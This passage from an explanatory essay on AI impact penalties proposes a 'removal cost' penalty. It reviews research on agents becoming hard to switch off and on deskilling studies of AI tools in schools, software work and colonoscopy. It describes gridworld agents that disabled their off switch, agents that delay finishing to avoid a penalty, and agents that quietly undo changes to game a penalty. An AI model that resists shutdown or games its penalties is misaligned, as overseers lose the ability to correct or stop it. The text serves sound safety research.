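A critic argued that the method discourages an agent from repairing damage it has caused, because after a very harmful action it compares each new action with doing nothing in the damaged world. Turner replied that people should want this, because an agent that has just done something terrible probably misunderstands the world, and its repairs might be terrible too. It is better, Turner argued, for the agent to stay passive while people shut it down and clean up.

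The critic agreed that an agent should do nothing if it can tell that people are moving to shut it down over a mistake. But people might take a long time to notice the damage. Some damage comes from bad luck, such as an earthquake, and the agent may fully understand that. In such cases the critic thought the agent should help put things right.

Turner is right about half-finished plans, at least when the agent's forecasts are good. Suppose the theatre agent starts moving every patient to a new timetable, and stopping it midway would leave Monday double-booked. A forecast in which the agent acts once and then stays idle includes the double booking. If the double booking makes the auxiliary goals harder to achieve, the agent incurs the penalty as soon as it starts the move.

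Way A is different because stopping the agent is dangerous even when no plan is half-finished. The idle forecast scores what *the agent* could achieve if it started work again at the end of the idle period, even though Krakovna and colleagues assume that doing nothing for one step has the same effect as being switched off for that step. For the hospital, the method would forecast a week without the agent and then score how well the agent could cope with the backlog on its return. The patients who went untreated that week count only if their cases make the agent's own goals harder to reach.

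Turner's reply also assumes that people will shut down an agent that has done harm, but in Way A they would tolerate up to 92 units of harm a year before shutting it down. The critic's objection is stronger here than in the original debate because a passive agent would leave the planners out of practice while the manager kept it running. Plans under attainable utility preservation may be safe to interrupt, but they can leave people badly off without the agent.

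Turner later doubted the wider approach, saying in another interview (AXRP, 2021) that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural way to produce the alignment properties people want from a transformative AI agent. That doubt would apply equally to a penalty on removal cost, which is also a term in an objective.

### Future tasks

People often want an agent to do something else after its current task. A robot that breaks a vase on its way across the room can't put flowers in it afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use this idea to give the agent an extra reward for staying able to do later tasks:

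$$\text{extra reward} = \beta D \sum_i p_i v_i$$

$$v_i = E\left[\gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n'_i)}\right]$$

In each future task $i$, the agent must reach a particular goal state. The agent receives that task with probability $p_i$ and gets credit $v_i$ for being able to do it. It would need $n_i$ steps to finish the task from the actual state and $n'_i$ steps from the default state, which is where the world would be by now under a default policy such as doing nothing. The discount factor is $\gamma$, and $\beta$ sets how much later tasks matter compared with the present one. $D$ is 1 if the present task has ended and otherwise $1-\gamma$, which represents the chance that the task ends now.

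To compute the reward, the designer draws a future task, works out how long the agent would need to complete it from the actual state and from the default state, and uses the longer time. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the agent needs 10 steps from the actual state but would have needed only 4 from the default state. Its credit for that task is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, instead of $0.95^4$, or about 0.81. If it needed only 2 steps from the actual state, it would still get 0.81. Without this cap, an agent would gain by taking food away from a hungry person, because later tasks might involve the food.

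The paper shows that this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability in a world without chance events. Its justification is different, since a designer can ask which future tasks are likely instead of which states exist.

The hardest tests were puzzles in which an agent collects coins by pushing boxes out of its way. Agents without the extra reward left every box stuck, two in the smaller puzzle and three in the larger. An agent with a reward for being able to return to its starting point did the same, because collecting a coin already made a return impossible and a stuck box could not reduce that reward further. With an exact calculation of future tasks, the agent left no box stuck in the smaller puzzle. The exact calculation needed too much memory in the larger puzzle, so the researchers estimated the values with a neural network, and the agent left about one of the three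 boxes stuck on average.

A future-task reward assumes that the agent will still be there to do the next task. If the theatre agent later has to schedule intensive-care beds, it could do that equally well in Way A or Way B. Moving to Way A therefore does not reduce its future-task reward unless some of the future tasks involve the planners' skill.

Adding tasks that mention removal would be of limited help, because such a task describes a single moment and the hospital needs people who can keep the theatres running week after week. Suppose one goal state is "the agent is off and Monday's list is ready". The agent could write Monday's list and then switch itself off, and it would count as able to do the task. If a surgeon then fell ill on Tuesday, nobody could repair the list.

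### Considerate agents

The fourth method includes other people directly. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticise the three earlier approaches for considering only how an agent's actions affect its own future abilities. In their basic set-up, the agent works alone until it reaches a *terminal* state, where its work is over. Only then do others act in the world it has left behind. The agent's reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

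$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

The agent's own task reward is $r_1$. Each $V$ is one possible account of how well others will do from a given state onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability that it is correct. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the paper's *caring coefficients*, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's future count. At the end of its work, the agent receives the expected future value for others, discounted by one step and multiplied by $\alpha_2$.

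This registers removal cost only if $V$ does not assume that the agent is still working. The basic version makes no such assumption, because the others start only once the agent has finished. In the hospital, $V(s')$ would be the fallback level, 70 in Way A and 100 in Way B, so the agent is penalized for weakening the hospital.

The paper also gives two variants that treat the hospital differently. One caps each $V(s')$ at its value in the state where the agent began, so the agent loses reward for leaving people worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off. The other, for agents and people who act at the same time, adds the rewards that others receive at each step while the agent works. The figures below show what each version would count for the hospital's patients and staff, assuming a year with the agent, then a year without it, and no discounting.

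| Version | Way A | Way B | Way C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' value after the agent finishes | 70 | 100 | 115 |
| Others' value after the agent finishes, capped at the starting level | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Others' reward while the agent works | 162 | 160 | 150 |

Suppose the agent's own reward equals the value it delivers while running, and $\alpha_1$ is 1. Under the first version, Way A earns $162 + 70\alpha_2$ and Way B earns $160 + 100\alpha_2$, so the agent prefers Way B when $\alpha_2$ exceeds $2/30$, or about 0.07. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds about 0.67, it chooses Way C and builds the lasting tools. Under the capped version, the agent also switches from Way A to Way B when $\alpha_2$ exceeds about 0.07, but it never has a reason to choose Way C over Way B. The capped version is very close to a penalty on fallback damage, provided the hospital would have stayed at its starting level without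 the agent.

The third version doesn't register the damage at all. Way A is best for patients while the agent runs, so the more the agent cares about others, the more strongly it prefers Way A. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that this version can also cover people who act later, if the agent keeps receiving reward until everyone else has finished. For the hospital, that would mean also counting the year after the agent is removed.

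Their experiments include something close to fallback damage. Two agents must each build a box in a factory, with only one key between them. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can't finish. In the sequential test, an agent with weight $\alpha_2 = 0$ kept the key. With a small positive weight, it returned the key before leaving. With larger weights, it also carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for its successor, which considerably reduced its own reward.

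When both agents worked at the same time, the researchers reported exact totals.

| Weight on the other agent, $\alpha_2$ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile at a weight of $1/90$, or about 0.011. Above a weight of 1, the first agent also lets the second go ahead, which transfers 8 points from the first to the second. A small amount of concern for others prevents nearly all the harm here because the first agent loses so little by returning the key. Way B has a similar advantage over Way A.

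Only the sequential version therefore measures what people lose when the agent is gone, but it has two weaknesses. It needs realistic estimates of how others will fare, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain them. It also applies the penalty only when the agent finishes. If designers measure the hospital's value from the never-deployed level, Way A adds −30 at the end, but an agent that never finishes avoids this penalty.

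The paper acknowledges this incentive and proves that it disappears under certain conditions. If every step gives the agent negative reward, later rewards count as much as early ones, and the agent can finish from every state, then carrying on forever would lose it an infinite amount of reward, so the best policy must finish at some point. The proof doesn't cover the theatre agent, which earns points for completed operations and can gain from every extra day. Even if the manager decides when the agent stops, Way A makes the manager reluctant to stop it, and each postponement also delays the penalty. To close this gap, designers would have to penalize the agent while it is still running, using an estimate of how people would manage if it stopped now.

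## Building a penalty on removal cost

Designers could adapt attainable utility preservation to estimate how people would manage if the agent stopped now. They would measure people's attainable utility, rather than the agent's, in a simulated future where the agent is off.

The penalty below combines three published ideas: the auxiliary goals from attainable utility preservation, the simulated shutdown from the caution condition, and the concern for other people's prospects from the work on considerate agents. No one appears to have published a test of the combination, so it is a proposal rather than an established method.

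### The construction

For each auxiliary goal $i$, let $F_i(s)$ be the best expected score that people could reach on that goal from situation $s$ without the agent:

$$F_i(s) = \max_{h \in \Pi(s)} E\big[\text{score on goal } i \text{ over the next } T \text{ months} \;\big|\; s,\ h,\ \text{agent off}\big]$$

$\Pi(s)$ is the set of plans $h$ that the people in situation $s$ could actually carry out. Without this restriction, the maximum would include perfect theatre lists that no human planner could produce, and a hospital whose planners had lost all practice would look as capable as before. $F_i$ is therefore the fallback level for one goal. The penalty compares it in two situations, $s_a$ after the agent's action $a$ and $s_{\text{base}}$ under the baseline:

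$$P(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(F_i(s_{\text{base}}) - F_i(s_a)\big), \qquad R_{\text{new}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda P(s,a)$$

The function $f$ determines which differences count. With $f(d) = \max(d,0)$, only decreases in people's abilities count, and with $f(d) = |d|$, increases count as well. Krakovna and colleagues call any measure of this form a *value-difference measure* and show that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are both special cases.

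In pseudocode, the agent's reward for one step is:

```
function new_reward(s, a):
    s_act  = predict(s, a)         # situation after the action
    s_base = baseline(s)           # situation to compare it with
    total  = 0
    for each auxiliary goal g:
        with_action   = average score of people on g,
                        simulated from s_act with the agent off
        with_baseline = average score of people on g,
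                        simulated from s_base with the agent off
        total = total + f(with_baseline - with_action)
    return R(s, a) - lambda * total / number_of_goals
```

Suppose the theatre agent builds a month's lists alone, and the planners lose a little practice. In a simulated year without the agent, the results on three goals are 2, 1 and 0 units worse than if the planners had built that month's lists. The average is 1, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the agent's reward for the month falls by 0.5.

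The simulations need many runs because a hospital's results vary greatly by chance from year to year. Suppose a goal's score has a standard deviation of 5 units from one simulated year to the next, and the designers average 50 runs for each situation. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1 unit. If the penalty counts only decreases, chance increases can't offset chance decreases, so an action with no effect still receives an average penalty of about 0.4 units. Using the same sequence of emergencies and staff illnesses in both simulations removes most of this error.

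Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a problem with environments so sensitive that almost any action looks like a large impact. Either the agent does nothing, or the designers lower the penalty weight so far that it no longer prevents real side effects. Lindner et al. recommend comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances instead of two particular courses of events. Averaging the results of many runs approximates this.

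The formula penalizes only fallback damage. Designers who also want to penalize forgone service would need another simulation in which the agent keeps running. They would then add to the penalty some fraction of the amount by which the level in that simulation exceeds the never-deployed level.

### Whose values the penalty uses

A penalty based on the caution condition is open to the same objection as the condition itself. It requires people's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could simply have an agent maximize it. Carey and Everitt add that an agent that accepts correction is supposed to remain safe even when its designers have made mistakes, including mistakes about what people value. A method that needs the correct utility function as an input fails when designers make that kind of mistake.

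The usual reply is to track many auxiliary goals instead. This relies on a pattern Turner and colleagues saw in their gridworlds, where harm to one goal tended to harm many others. The same pattern is plausible for the theatres, because a planner who cannot repair a list by hand also cannot shorten the queue, protect urgent cases or limit overtime. Way A therefore lowers the fallback level on nearly every goal that involves operations.

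The reply is weaker when a few losses matter far more than the rest. Suppose the designers track 20 goals, only one of which concerns emergencies, and the hospital without an agent scores 100 on each. The agent could take over all emergency rescheduling while the planners keep building the routine lists. After removal, the emergency score would fall by 80 and the other 19 would stay the same. Or the agent could move the lists to a screen layout that slows the planners down slightly, which would lower all 20 scores by 5.

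| Change | Average fall over 20 goals | Real loss if emergencies carry half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes over emergency rescheduling | 4 | 40 |
| Agent adopts the slower screen layout | 5 | 5 |

The penalty is larger for the nuisance than for the danger. Changing $\lambda$ can't correct this, because $\lambda$ multiplies both figures. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent runs a chemical plant and its designers penalize the mass of waste it releases. The agent picks the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release only harmless gases. The plant closes if the penalty weight is high, and it may poison the surroundings if the weight is low.

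Adding more goals solves only part of the problem. If one goal in twenty concerns emergencies, a random set of five goals has no emergency goals 77% of the time, while a set of sixty has none only 5% of the time. But emergency goals still make up about a twentieth of any large random set, so the average fall settles near 4 however many goals the designers add.

Designers could weight the goals. Giving emergencies half the weight would raise the penalty for taking them over from 4 to 40. Designers could also replace the average with the largest fall on any goal, which gives 80 for the emergencies and 5 for the screen layout. However, the largest fall is oversensitive to minor goals. If one goal is to keep an old wall chart up to date, losing the chart could count as much as losing emergency cover, so the designers would have to list only goals whose loss is serious.

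Both remedies require some knowledge of what people value, but much less than a full utility function. A hospital can say that emergencies come first without knowing how many hours of overtime a one-day shorter wait is worth. Mistakes are also less dangerous in a penalty. If an agent maximizes a wrong utility function, the mistake affects everything it does, whereas a wrong weight in the penalty penalizes some kinds of dependence too lightly. The objection therefore shows that random goals are not enough, but it doesn't defeat the penalty. Lindner and colleagues consider specifying the value of side effects an open problem, and they warn that designers can get these value functions wrong just as they get rewards wrong.

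### The baseline

The designers also have to choose a baseline to compare the agent's action with. The *starting-state baseline* is the fallback level on the day the agent arrived. The *never-deployed baseline* is the level the hospital would be at today if the agent had never been deployed. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the level that would follow if the agent did nothing at this step, given the hospital's current state.

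Instead of the never-deployed baseline, much of the literature uses a similar one in which the agent is present but has always been idle. The two can differ because an agent's mere presence can change its surroundings, as Lindner and colleagues note. If the hospital's managers dismissed the planners on the day they signed the contract for the agent, the planners would be gone in the idle baseline but still there in the never-deployed one.

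Two cases show how the choice of baseline affects the penalty. In the first, the agent does the planners' work, and their skill falls by one unit a month for 30 months, taking the fallback level from 100 to 70. This assumes that planners who build a month's lists themselves keep their skill steady, and that only decreases count. With either fixed baseline, starting state or never deployed, the damage is 1 in the first month, 2 in the second and 30 in the last. Penalizing the agent for all of it every month gives a total of 465, because each lost unit counts again in every later month. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 1 each month and the total is 30.

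Designers can remove the repetition by penalizing only the change in damage. If $D_t$ is the damage in month $t$, the agent's penalty for that month is $\lambda(D_t - D_{t-1})$, which is negative when the damage shrinks. The monthly penalties add up to $\lambda(D_{30} - D_0) = 30\lambda$, so all three baselines give the same total in this case.

In the second case the agent works in Way B and the planners stay in practice, but in month 10 the hospital dismisses them. The fallback level immediately drops from 100 to 70. The damage charged now depends on the baseline and sometimes on the hospital's reason for dismissing them.

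| Baseline | Planners lose practice | Hospital dismisses them because it has the agent | Hospital dismisses them in a budget cut that would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Never deployed | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for every loss, whatever caused it. The agent could then gain by interfering with the budget cut, for example by withholding the figures that managers need to plan it. Krakovna and colleagues observed this kind of interference in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Agents with a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, under both the relative reachability and the attainable utility penalty. With the other two baselines, the agents left the dish alone and scored close to the optimum.

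The never-deployed baseline excludes the budget cut because the hospital would have lost its planners without the agent too. It does count dismissals that the agent's good work encouraged, though whether an agent should be held responsible for reliance that people choose is a separate question. The stepwise baseline excludes both, because the planners leave whether or not the agent builds this month's lists. The stepwise result would change if the simulation included the managers' reactions. Suppose one idle month would make the managers hesitate, lowering the chance of dismissal from 50% to 40%. The agent would then be charged 10% of 30 units, or 3 units, for building the lists.

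#### Damage that appears later

The stepwise baseline can miss slow damage completely. Suppose the agent fills the training room with extra operations, so the hospital cancels its course for new planners. Twelve months later, two experienced planners retire without replacements and the fallback level drops by 12 units. If the simulation covers only twelve months, it ends before the loss begins and the charge is zero. A year later, the shortage is part of the current situation whether the agent acts or not, so the agent is never charged for it.

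A longer simulation includes the damage, but averaging in the months before the loss lowers the charge. Over 24 months the loss affects half the period, so the charge is 6, and over 36 months it is 8. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed end date by weighting the result $k$ steps ahead by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and summing over all future steps. With a monthly $\gamma$ of 0.98, the months from the twelfth onwards account for 78% of the weight, and the charge is about 9.4.

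Long forecasts of this kind usually assume that the agent stays idle after its action. Lindner and colleagues criticise this assumption because it rules out plans with several steps, such as a jump that requires the agent to prepare its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. For removal cost, though, the idle forecast is right, because designers want to know what happens if people switch the agent off partway through a plan. If the hospital can rely on six weeks' notice, the designers could let the simulated agent carry out a handover before it goes idle.

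The fixed baselines do register the shortage when it arrives, even with a short simulation. But the penalty comes a year after the action that caused it, so an agent that does not plan that far ahead would still let the hospital cancel the course.

#### When doing nothing is harmful

The stepwise baseline has another weakness, which grows as the hospital becomes more dependent. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

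Something similar happens in a hospital that depends on the agent. Suppose a month without the agent leaves a backlog, and the backlog lowers the following year's fallback level by 0.1 units for every unit of skill the planners have already lost. In the first month nobody has lost any skill, so doing nothing is harmless and the agent's penalty for working is the full 1 unit. In the second month doing nothing would lower the fallback level by 0.1 units, so the penalty falls to 0.9. By the eleventh month, when the agent has become hard to remove, an idle agent would do as much harm through the backlog as a working one does through lost practice, and the penalty reaches zero. The total penalty over 30 months is 5.5 units instead of 30.

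Designers can avoid this by replacing "do nothing" with a safer default. The car might follow the road by default. For the theatres, the default might be that the planners build the month's lists and the agent checks them, so the planners get practice and patients still get their operations. Lindner and colleagues caution that experts may not always be able to design a safe default, and they consider the problem unsolved for tasks that need continuous control.

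#### Undoing earlier effects

Researchers introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes its own effects to bring the world closer to the baseline. For example, it might rescue a vase for a reward and then put the vase back in danger. But offsetting can also be useful. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With the stepwise baseline and a long forecast, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty.

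Most of the offsetting that a removal penalty could encourage is useful. If the planners' ability has fallen to 70 and the agent retrains them to 100, a penalty with a fixed baseline cancels the 30 units it added earlier. The agent cannot gain by repeatedly damaging and repairing the hospital, because the penalty cancelled never exceeds the penalty added. Offsetting can still be harmful when the task itself reduces an ability. For example, if the hospital asks the agent to replace a paper booking system and one auxiliary goal depends on paper bookings, the agent could reduce its penalty by quietly bringing the paper back.

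An earlier proposal was to permit all offsetting and prevent the harmful kind by rewarding the agent in every state where its task is complete. Lindner and colleagues warn that this would give the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, because it would keep earning reward after finishing its task. The proposal is therefore a poor fit for a penalty meant to keep the agent removable.

The never-deployed baseline with refunds seems the best starting point for removal cost. It measures fallback damage as defined, rewards repair and does not weaken as dependence grows. Its main disadvantage is that nobody can observe how the hospital would have fared had it never bought an agent, so after several years any estimate is partly guesswork. The stepwise baseline needs only a comparison from the present situation and better separates the agent's effects from other people's decisions.

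### Whether improvements should count

The remaining choice is the function $f$. Three versions of $f$ give different results for the four ways of running the theatres, measured against a baseline of 100, the level if the agent had never been deployed.

| Way | Fallback level | Every change counts | Only decreases count | Increases earn credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
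| C | 115 | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty counts every change, it penalizes the agent in Way C for leaving the hospital with better tools than it had before. This penalty is half the one in Way A. Lindner and colleagues raise the same problem in their chemical plant example. If the agent there found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, people would want it to do so, but a penalty on all change would discourage the agent from doing it.

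If increases earn credit, the agent has a reason to build lasting tools, but it can also offset a loss in one ability with gains in others. Suppose it takes over emergency rescheduling, which lowers the value for that goal by 80, and builds tools that raise the values for the other 19 goals by 5 each. The penalty is then $(80 - 95)/20 = -0.75$, so the agent would earn a small bonus for leaving the hospital unable to handle emergencies. If only decreases count, the penalty is $80/20 = 4$, because gains elsewhere can't cancel the loss.

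Penalizing only decreases seems best for people's abilities, but impact measures that penalize only decreases in the agent's own abilities can fail the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues ran this test in the Survival Incentive environment, where the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables the switch. They compared variants of three measures. The simplest, *unreachability*, penalizes an agent for making it harder to get back to the baseline state.

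| Measure | What counts | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Difficulty of returning | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Relative reachability | Only decreases | Left the switch alone | Disabled the switch |
| Relative reachability | Every change | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Attainable utility | Only decreases | Left the switch alone | Disabled the switch |
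| Attainable utility | Every change | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |

Unreachability and relative reachability gave the same results with and without discounting. The researchers tested attainable utility only with discounting. The inaction baseline here is an agent that has always been idle. The starting-state variants probably passed because disabling the switch is irreversible.

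Turner and colleagues ran their own version and got mostly the same results. Their decrease-only variant, which used the stepwise baseline, also disabled the switch. Their starting-state variant counted every change but, unlike the starting-state variants in the table, still disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues used the best-performing weight for each variant, which may explain the difference. They also report that the contrast between penalizing decreases and penalizing all changes disappeared in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

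The fault takes a different form in a penalty on removal cost. $F_i$ measures what people can do once the agent is off, in a simulation where removal always works. If the theatre agent disables its off switch, the planners are as capable as before in both simulations, so the penalty is zero whether $f$ counts every change or only decreases.

Designers could make the simulation more realistic by having the managers press the switch and then following what happens. In Way B, a working switch takes the hospital to 100. If the agent has disabled the switch, the agent keeps running and the hospital stays at 160, which the simulation would record as an improvement of 60 units. A penalty that counts only decreases would ignore this improvement. Counting every change would penalize disabling the switch, but it would also penalize the tools in Way C.

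It is simpler to protect the switch separately. Carey and Everitt likewise treat obedience and caution as separate conditions. One option is to count only decreases in people's abilities after removal and add the original attainable utility penalty, which counts every change in the agent's own abilities:

$$R_{\text{new}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda P_{\text{people}}(s,a) - \mu P_{\text{agent}}(s,a)$$

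The weight $\mu$ sets the strength of the second penalty. Overman and Bayati note that penalizing absolute change helps avoid incentives to preserve specific capabilities. That is a reason to penalize absolute change in $P_{\text{agent}}$, since designers do not want the agent to protect its own position. $P_{\text{people}}$, however, is meant to preserve a specific capability, because the hospital needs planners who can run the theatres without the agent.

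## Estimating the cost for systems already in use

To compute the penalty, designers have to simulate a hospital without its agent, and they need real data to check the simulation. Some data exist for AI tools already in use: trials that take a tool away, bans and outages that cut off access without warning, economists' surveys of what users would accept to give a tool up, and the plans banks have to make for losing their suppliers. These sources give a rough idea of what people lose when a tool is removed, though each captures a different part of the removal cost. None of them shows that an AI sought to become indispensable.

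### Trials that withdraw access

Researchers can measure a fallback level directly by giving people a tool, taking it away and then testing them. A comparison group that never had the tool can take the same test, and its score gives the never-deployed level.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had input from teachers and was instructed to give hints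 instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

On the practice problems, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base to get through the practice problems without learning how to solve them.

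This is close to the contrast between Way A, where the agent does the planners' work, and Way B, where they stay in practice. If the control group's score counts as 100 on both tests, students using GPT Base, the plain chatbot, scored 148 while they had it and 83 without it. Students using GPT Tutor, the guarded version, scored 227 with it and near 100 without it. The removal cost was therefore about 65 for GPT Base and about 127 for GPT Tutor, even though only GPT Base left students worse off than the control group. A school that compared only these totals would wrongly choose GPT Base.

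These sums are rough because they give 1% of a practice score the same weight as 1% of an exam score. The two tools also differed in more than the guard. In the hospital table, Way A is slightly better than Way B while the agent runs, but GPT Tutor was better than GPT Base during practice too, and the teachers' input may explain part of that advantage.

The students had failed to gain a skill that their classmates gained, rather than losing one they already had. Comparing their exam scores with their own scores in September might have shown no harm, since they may still have learned some mathematics in between. Only a comparison with the control group shows what they missed. The same problem would affect trainee planners at the hospital, who could spend two years beside the agent without ever learning to build a list.

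#### Learning on the job

Adults at work can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who had never used a particular Python library. The developers had up to 35 minutes to work on two coding tasks, and half of them had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

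The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper calls this 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) The biggest gap was on debugging (finding out why code fails). Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The assisted group saved little time in exchange. They averaged about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 unassisted developers ran out of time on the second task, while none of the assisted ones did.

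Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how the developers used the assistant. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz in 22 minutes, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39% in 19.5 minutes. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so perhaps the keener developers both asked better questions and learned more. The quiz also came straight after one short task, so it doesn't measure skill a month later.

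*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who had none. The unassisted students took nearly twice as long on one task (11.4 minutes against 5.9), but 48 hours later only 4% of them could not recall a single line of their own code, compared with 41% of the assisted students. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more often. Still, scores with the AI systematically overestimated how well people later did without it, so a manager who judges the planners by the lists they produce with the agent may overestimate how well they would do alone.

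One trial found a benefit instead of damage. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Students with AI scored higher on later tests taken without it, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted for those who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The lasting gain resembles Way C, where people keep something useful after the agent goes.

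*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, puts this gain at 0.27 standard deviations among 211 students. It also reports a group of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help raised immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These studies show a fairly consistent pattern, but according to the survey, researchers usually randomize only access to AI and then observe how people use it. GPT Base and GPT Tutor are stronger evidence on this point because Bastani and colleagues assigned the style of help themselves.

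#### Doctors who already had the skill

The hospital's planners were competent before they began using the agent, so the closest evidence is about experienced doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

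Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021, with the tool on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the centres introduced the tool, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations without the tool and 25.3% of the 734 with it.

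These three figures correspond to the three levels in the identity. The removal cost is 25.3 − 22.4, or 2.9 percentage points. The forgone service is 25.3 − 28.4, or −3.1, and the fallback damage is 28.4 − 22.4, or 6.0. A centre that compared days with and without the tool would conclude that the tool helps and keep it, even though its doctors found more adenomas before they had it. Comparing the same users with the tool on and off measures the removal cost, not the benefit of having adopted the tool.

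Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have inflated the benefits reported in earlier randomized trials. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

The Polish figures deserve some caution. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance, so the forgone service may be zero or slightly positive. Nobody assigned the periods at random, and the number of examinations almost doubled between them, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long each examination lasted. The rate of advanced adenomas hardly changed, so the missed growths may mostly have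 been less serious ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the tool, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% afterward. The rate for the six experienced doctors stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

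The table expresses the main results in the terms of the identity. We take the never-deployed level from the control group for the school, but for the doctors we have to use the level before the tool arrived as a substitute.

| Study and group | Never deployed | Running | After removal | Removal cost | Forgone service | Fallback damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | 100 | 148 | 83 | 65 | 48 | 17 |
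| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | 100 | 227 | about 100 | about 127 | 127 | about 0 |
| Budzyń and colleagues (%) | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 2.9 | −3.1 | 6.0 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced (%) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 3.2 | 7.6 | −4.4 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced (%) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The figure of −4.4 probably makes the tool look better than it is. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations after the tool's removal came on average 17 months later than those before its introduction. They might have reached 36% or more without any AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

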